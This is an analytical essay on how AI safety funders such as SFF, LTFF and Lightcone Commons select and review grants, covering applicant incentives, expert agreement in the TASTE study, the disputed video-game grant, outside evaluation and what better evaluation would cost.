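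SFF also can't use ratings to learn about good projects that every Speculator turned down, unless a recommender rescues one. It has no reliable way to take later results into account because, as Zach complains, nobody there is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Most recommenders in his round had never done the job before. A returning recommender may remember how a project turned out, but SFF doesn't go back and correct the Speculator's earlier rating.

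### How applicants respond

Applicants also learn from the process how to get funded. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published an account of the S-Process explaining that it rewarded large requests and easily understood stories backed by credible people. Recommenders at the time entered only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve between them. Suppose the curve falls in a straight line to zero at the amount requested, and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 60% of the first. An applicant who asks for $100,000 gets $40,000, but would get $200,000 by asking for $500,000.

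In 2024 Mowshowitz saw many applicants request far more than they had ever spent. His post may not have been the only cause, since he also found that nearly every organisation wanted to expand. He rechecked the applications to see whether the requests were reasonable and tried to reward modest ones. SFF had also changed its software, so a recommender could now give the first $100,000 a very high value and anything beyond it almost none. He guessed that asking for more still helped a little, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

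Checking on organisations whenever they ask for more money also has a drawback. Mowshowitz describes constant pressure on them to justify their existence, with little extra reward for an outsized success. A research project with a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year has about a 73% chance of no breakthrough after three years, even if it was an excellent bet. A funder that renews grants only when it sees results will drop most such projects, and organisations that expect this will choose safer work. Retroactive funding could reward the rare big success, but Mowshowitz found little enthusiasm for it at the scale needed.

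### More applications, and a new platform

SFF's process came under more strain in 2026. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that his fourth round had over 200 applications even after the Speculators' filter, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes per application. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds each. Zach thinks he read no applications in full, and recommenders often used AI summaries.

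A member of SFF's team replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and divided the closer investigations among themselves. Zach himself thought SFF's grants were moderately good and guessed they probably achieved more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget.

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's fast grants, launched an alternative, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). It keeps the basic S-Process but is open to any funder he trusts with applicants' information, and he plans to run a round every three months. Evaluators can review only the applications on subjects they know. In later rounds, they will also be able to see past comments about an applicant if the commenters agreed to share them, which could give the platform some of the institutional memory that SFF lacks.

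Lightcone Commons also has fast grants but repays them differently. If someone gives a project $10,000 early and the next round also funds the project, the $10,000 goes back into that person's grant budget. Habryka encourages funders to add more for grants that evaluators later rate as highly impactful, and to repay part of the cost of near misses. As at SFF, the reward depends on the judgment of later evaluators.

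Funders can also let evaluators decide for them, after reading the evaluators' explanations or watching recordings of their debates. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, or $20,000 per $1 million. This pays for more careful work, but evaluators earn it by convincing funders, who don't know the outcomes either. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone Commons had decided that round's grants by mid-November 2026, which is too recent to show whether it chooses better than SFF.

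### Do experts agree about good research?

All these systems depend on people being able to recognise promising work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far AI safety researchers agree about which work is promising. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

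Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two people in the other pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49% afterwards. Only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident after discussion did clearly better than chance, matching 68% of the time. Sempere had suggested checking his group's convergence against a separate group. In this similar check on a different task, discussion alone did not bring people closer to those outside the conversation.

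Experts agreed much more when one proposal seemed far better than the other. Baig and colleagues built their test for AI models from 92 such pairs, each scored at least two points apart by a strongly confident researcher. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to a typical set of applications, which also contains many close calls. But the higher agreement on clear cases suggests that grantmakers can pick out clear favourites more reliably than they can rank the proposals in the middle, which supports Mowshowitz's habit of looking for projects that stand out.

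The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92, while guessing would match 46 on average. If all 19 models had guessed independently, at least one would have done this well about half the time. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of real ability. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing. One common error was to favour the proposal that better answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this.

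A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. SFF's recommenders would have had nine minutes for each application if they had spread their 30 hours evenly over 200 applications. But unlike the researchers, who were judging AI-written proposals, recommenders can call the applicants and hear from colleagues who vouch for them. Mowshowitz trusts those signals most, and the experiment didn't test how well they work.

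## Do funders answer to anyone, and would better evaluation be worth its cost?

When nobody can measure what a grant achieved, donors and applicants depend on grantmakers to explain their decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did this at length in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), which covers $875,150 paid to 21 grantees. For each grant, the manager most excited about it explained why. One manager recommended a PhD student's work on limiting an AI system's side effects, but called the approach very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. The manager admired how the student worked and deferred to researchers who thought more highly of the idea. Another manager disclosed that they had co-founded a company with the researcher they were recommending.

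By November 2019 the fund's managers were short of time. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka blamed restructuring, fundraising and other commitments for that round's much shorter explanations. Applications then rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34, worth about $1.3 million, to 263, worth about $9.1 million. The managers still worked part-time, generally for three to ten hours a week.

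Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in 2021, stopped requiring payout reports and relied on a public database of grants instead. She also let grantees opt out of public reporting. When she stepped down in 2023, she described this as a choice between adding to public knowledge and making more good grants, and said she had always cared more about the grants. She had hoped managers would keep publishing explanations voluntarily, but conceded that in hindsight they were obviously not going to without encouragement.

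Applicants were waiting 54 days on average for an answer, so the time pressure was real. But written reasoning also helps a fund learn, because a later reviewer needs it to tell a bad decision from bad luck. When Giving What We Can evaluated LTFF in 2023, it wanted the fund to keep more and better records of its reasoning.

The fund resumed publishing payout reports, but they were incomplete. The report for January 2022 to April 2023 left out 52 grantees, who had received $1.41 million. The report for the 11 months to March 2024, by Linchuan Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, left out 13 grantees ($529,819) and withheld the names of another 25 ($790,251). Zhang, its main author, had become warier of anonymous grants. The fund had intended them for cases involving sensitive personal situations or dangerous information, but he suspected that some grantees wanted anonymity just because they found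 having a public funder annoying. At least one other manager disagreed.

Even a complete payout report mostly explains why the grants were made. Zhang and colleagues highlighted seven grants and reported results for only some of them. For example, they reported that the recipient of $40,680 towards a master's degree had produced several publications and been accepted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to.

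Even when results are reported, people can disagree about their value. Zhang thought one $40,000 grant had supported work much like Anthropic's later, widely admired research on what happens inside AI models. A senior figure in AI safety who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's version gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible and said he lacked the expertise to judge.

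### The missing video game

In 2024 a critic searched LTFF's database for results and started a public argument about one grant. In July 2022 the fund had given Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no mention of the game outside EA Funds' own website. The studio's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic added that Robert Miles's videos already explained the problem clearly, and that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. The critic said many other grants looked worse, but chose this one because the recipient was a company, not an individual.

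Oliver Habryka, the main evaluator, conceded that the grant was bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it today. But he said most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer at market rates. He added that the fund made the grant when money was abundant, partly because of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and good opportunities were extremely hard to find.

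Habryka is right that one failure is weak evidence against a fund that takes risks. But as one commenter pointed out, a developer who is paid to make a game should be likely to produce one, even if hits-based giving can excuse a game that nobody plays or research that finds nothing. On that view the grant does suggest weak vetting, although a case picked by a critic can't show how common the problem was. Another commenter asked how a fund that expects most of its grants to fail could recognise a mistake. A 2022 estimate of the studio's chance of finishing the game would have helped answer this. Habryka called such grants extremely high-variance but gave no number.

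In practice, the fund held grantees accountable for their honesty and effort more than for their results. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said that grantees sent progress reports every six months, which managers used when the same people applied again. He believed the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund's agreements often allowed it to reclaim money for unsatisfactory progress, but Parikh was nervous about doing so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress in advance. He was much more comfortable reclaiming money that a grantee had spent on something else.

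Parikh agreed that the fund should publish more retrospectives. The fund had been disappointed with the work it commissioned, so he was looking for a better approach, and he thought this should be a priority for the next six months. In 2023, one of the fund's managers hoped to share data on its career training grants within a few months. Neither effort seems to have led to a published review before the fund closed.

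### Who was in a position to check?

One former manager left LTFF after FTX collapsed in 2022 and decided not to return, partly out of scepticism about moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". This person wrote that the managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or support, and proposed hiring full-time staff from a wider pool, even if those staff had less expertise. Outsiders could see some of these social ties in the 2019 reports, such as when a manager recommended a former co-founder, but they can't see them in a one-line database entry.

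The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, had power over the grants. Parikh wrote in 2026 that some of the grants that most excited him were legally complex or put CEA's reputation at risk, and that, to suit CEA, he had over time limited which grants he would consider. This accountability protects the charity but doesn't test whether the grants make AI safer.

Open Philanthropy was better placed to ask that question, since it supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022 and Bergal worked there. From 2023 LTFF distanced itself from Open Philanthropy, partly to make the fund and its grantees more independent. This may well have increased the variety of projects that got funded, but it also weakened LTFF's tie to the donor with the most expertise and leverage.

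Smaller donors could do little except stop giving. One of LTFF's managers suggested letting them reserve their donations for grants that the fund would disclose. A commenter objected that this would change almost nothing, because the fund could pay for its private grants with other donors' money. If 10% of spending is private, donors can reserve up to 90% of the money without affecting any grants. The manager replied that the remaining donors would object well before that point. If donors reserved 80% of the money, half of the rest would go to private grants.

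The closest thing to an outside inspection came from Giving What We Can, which evaluates grantmakers to decide which to recommend to donors. It says its researchers request information, identify the questions their decision depends on, share those questions with the grantmaker, and investigate until they can justify a verdict. In 2023 they spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. They had little expertise in the fields concerned and didn't always get all the relevant information.

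The evaluation of LTFF ran alongside one of a similar fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) drew on public statements, internal documents and the private reasoning behind a selection of grants. This kind of evidence can show whether a grantmaker thinks sensibly, but not whether the grants worked.

The standard for a recommendation is also relative, and LTFF met it partly because the researchers knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks. One reader complained that recommending LTFF alongside GiveWell suggested the two were comparably rigorous. A former staff member who wrote the LTFF evaluation replied that the aim is to find the option with the highest expected impact given a donor's worldview, which may not be the most carefully vetted one. That aim is reasonable, but a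 donor who sees only the list of recommendations can't tell how much vetting each one received.

### One fund closes and another opens

Giving What We Can listed a second evaluation of LTFF among its next priorities in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, but the fund closed first. Parikh said he didn't want to give the name to a new team because LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

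If he is right, the record is still worth reviewing, because some of those people are still making grants. LTFF's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, to be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, the grantmaking platform that Habryka launched. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The rest went to LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and came to roughly $1 million according to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*.

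The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, as the former LTFF manager had recommended. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with figures on grant sizes, response times and assessed impact, and explanations of representative grants. It wants donors to judge the new fund by these reports. It said the first would appear before the end of 2026, and it doesn't seem to have published one as of early December.

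Giving What We Can doesn't think its 2023 verdict on LTFF carries over to a fund with a new team and a different remit. In 2026 it approached eight grantmakers and evaluators that work on catastrophic risks, hoping to renew its recommendations. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The two funds it had relied on since 2023 were closing, and the Transformative AI Fund had just launched and had no track record to examine. Giving What We Can doesn't explain why the others weren't available or ready.

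Giving What We Can aimed to finish the nuclear evaluation by December but doesn't seem to have published it yet. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to be evaluated in early 2027. Until then, donors can't support AI safety through a grantmaker that Giving What We Can has vetted.

### What would better evaluation cost?

The easiest improvement is for fund managers to write down each grant's odds of success in advance. A commenter on the video game grant suggested that funds label their long shots beforehand, so that they can't call a grant a long shot only after it fails. Numerical odds would be better than a label. If managers give each of 100 independent grants a 10% chance of success, they should expect about ten successes. They would see four or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a result that poor would suggest they had been too optimistic. Managers could also give separate odds that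 a project will produce something and that the product will matter, which is the distinction at issue in the video game dispute. This would take a few minutes per grant. The odds can't show how much good a success did, and a manager could protect their record by giving everything low odds, so managers would also have to say how valuable a success would be.

Another commenter proposed finding out what happened by emailing every grantee a form that quotes their original application and asks how well they met their goals, with random audits to discourage dishonest answers. LTFF already collected progress reports, and Sempere suggested in his 2021 review that these could make such evaluations largely automatic. The forms would quickly identify projects that never produced anything. They would be much less informative about what would have happened without the grant, which the grantee may not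 know and has a motive to misjudge. Grantees caught exaggerating would also need to face serious consequences. If a fund audits 10% of forms, a grantee can expect to gain from exaggerating unless the harm from getting caught is at least nine times the benefit of getting away with it. Losing funders' trust may be that harmful to people who depend on only a few of them.

Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter anyone. One commenter suggested paying them 2% of what a fund grants. For a fund that grants $1 million a year, this would come to $60,000 over three years, which the commenter thought would pay a competent person to do a good review in four to six months. LTFF's average grant was about $42,000, so 2% would be about $840 per grant, or about eight hours of work at $100 an hour.

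That is more time than Sempere's experiment with Open Philanthropy's grants took. He estimated that it took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting everyone's time. He guessed that effective altruist funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that evaluating them all this way would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff. At the same rate, reviewing all of LTFF's 820 or so grants would take about 2,100 to 4,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $210,000 to $400,000, or roughly 1% of what the fund gave away.

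The real cost would probably be higher. Sempere's participants already knew something about Open Philanthropy's grants and had his summary of all nine, but a reviewer of LTFF's grants would have to track down hundreds of individuals. His method also produced estimates that often contradicted each other, and he recommends slower methods for important decisions.

Still, the review wouldn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. A fund that spends 2% of its budget on evaluation breaks even if its remaining grants become about 2% more valuable on average. The true threshold is lower, because the fund would pay for the review by cutting its least promising grants. If a review helped managers avoid one predictable failure in every twenty grants and move that money to grants of average quality, the fund would achieve about 5% more.

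It is doubtful that a review would teach managers anything reliable, because a few large successes may account for most of the value and conditions change within a few years. But other funders could also use the findings, and a single fund has little reason to count that benefit when it decides what to spend. Evaluation is therefore a good candidate for joint funding.

Publishing the findings could also harm the people reviewed. Sempere showed his verdicts on individual grants to some of LTFF's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful, but he did not publish most of the verdicts. He thought that most of the people whose projects failed had taken risks worth taking, and that a bad review could distress them or lead others to treat them poorly. His verdicts were also speculative, and a mistaken one could harm its subject disproportionately. A fund could avoid much of this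 harm by publishing results only for groups of grants. Parikh had suggested reviewing each type of work separately, such as technical research, governance and communications. Outsiders couldn't check the individual verdicts behind the group results, but a second evaluator with confidential access could check a sample.

Some proposals would change how funders pay instead of how they review. If LTFF had paid for the video game in two halves and required a playable prototype before the second, it might have saved $50,000. Parikh said the fund had sometimes staged payments and might have been wise to do so here. But he estimated that agreeing on criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. Staged payment therefore makes most sense for large grants with a definite product. It suits exploratory research poorly, because researchers should be free to drop a plan they learn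 was wrong.

Retroactive funders don't need to predict success, because they pay for work that already exists. Some people already ask for this kind of funding, and one funding request on Manifund was mostly for past work on how to communicate about AI safety. But someone has to cover the costs in the meantime, including those of projects that fail. If a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success, a retroactive funder has to pay $500,000 per success for such projects to break even on average. Few researchers can afford to wait for a one-in-ten chance of payment, so the scheme would favour people with savings unless early backers took on the risk for them.

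Backers currently have little reason to fund projects early. According to Lightcone Commons, investors in a company want to be first because early shares are cheap, whereas donors prefer to be last because someone else may pay for the project and leave them more money for the causes only they care about. Habryka's announcement of the platform described a partial remedy for its fast grants, in which the money returns to the backer's grant budget if the next round funds the same project. But simple repayment covers only the successes. Someone who gives $10,000 to each of ten projects, four of which get funded later, has $40,000 left to grant instead of $100,000. Later funders would have to pay back $25,000 for each success to restore the full budget.
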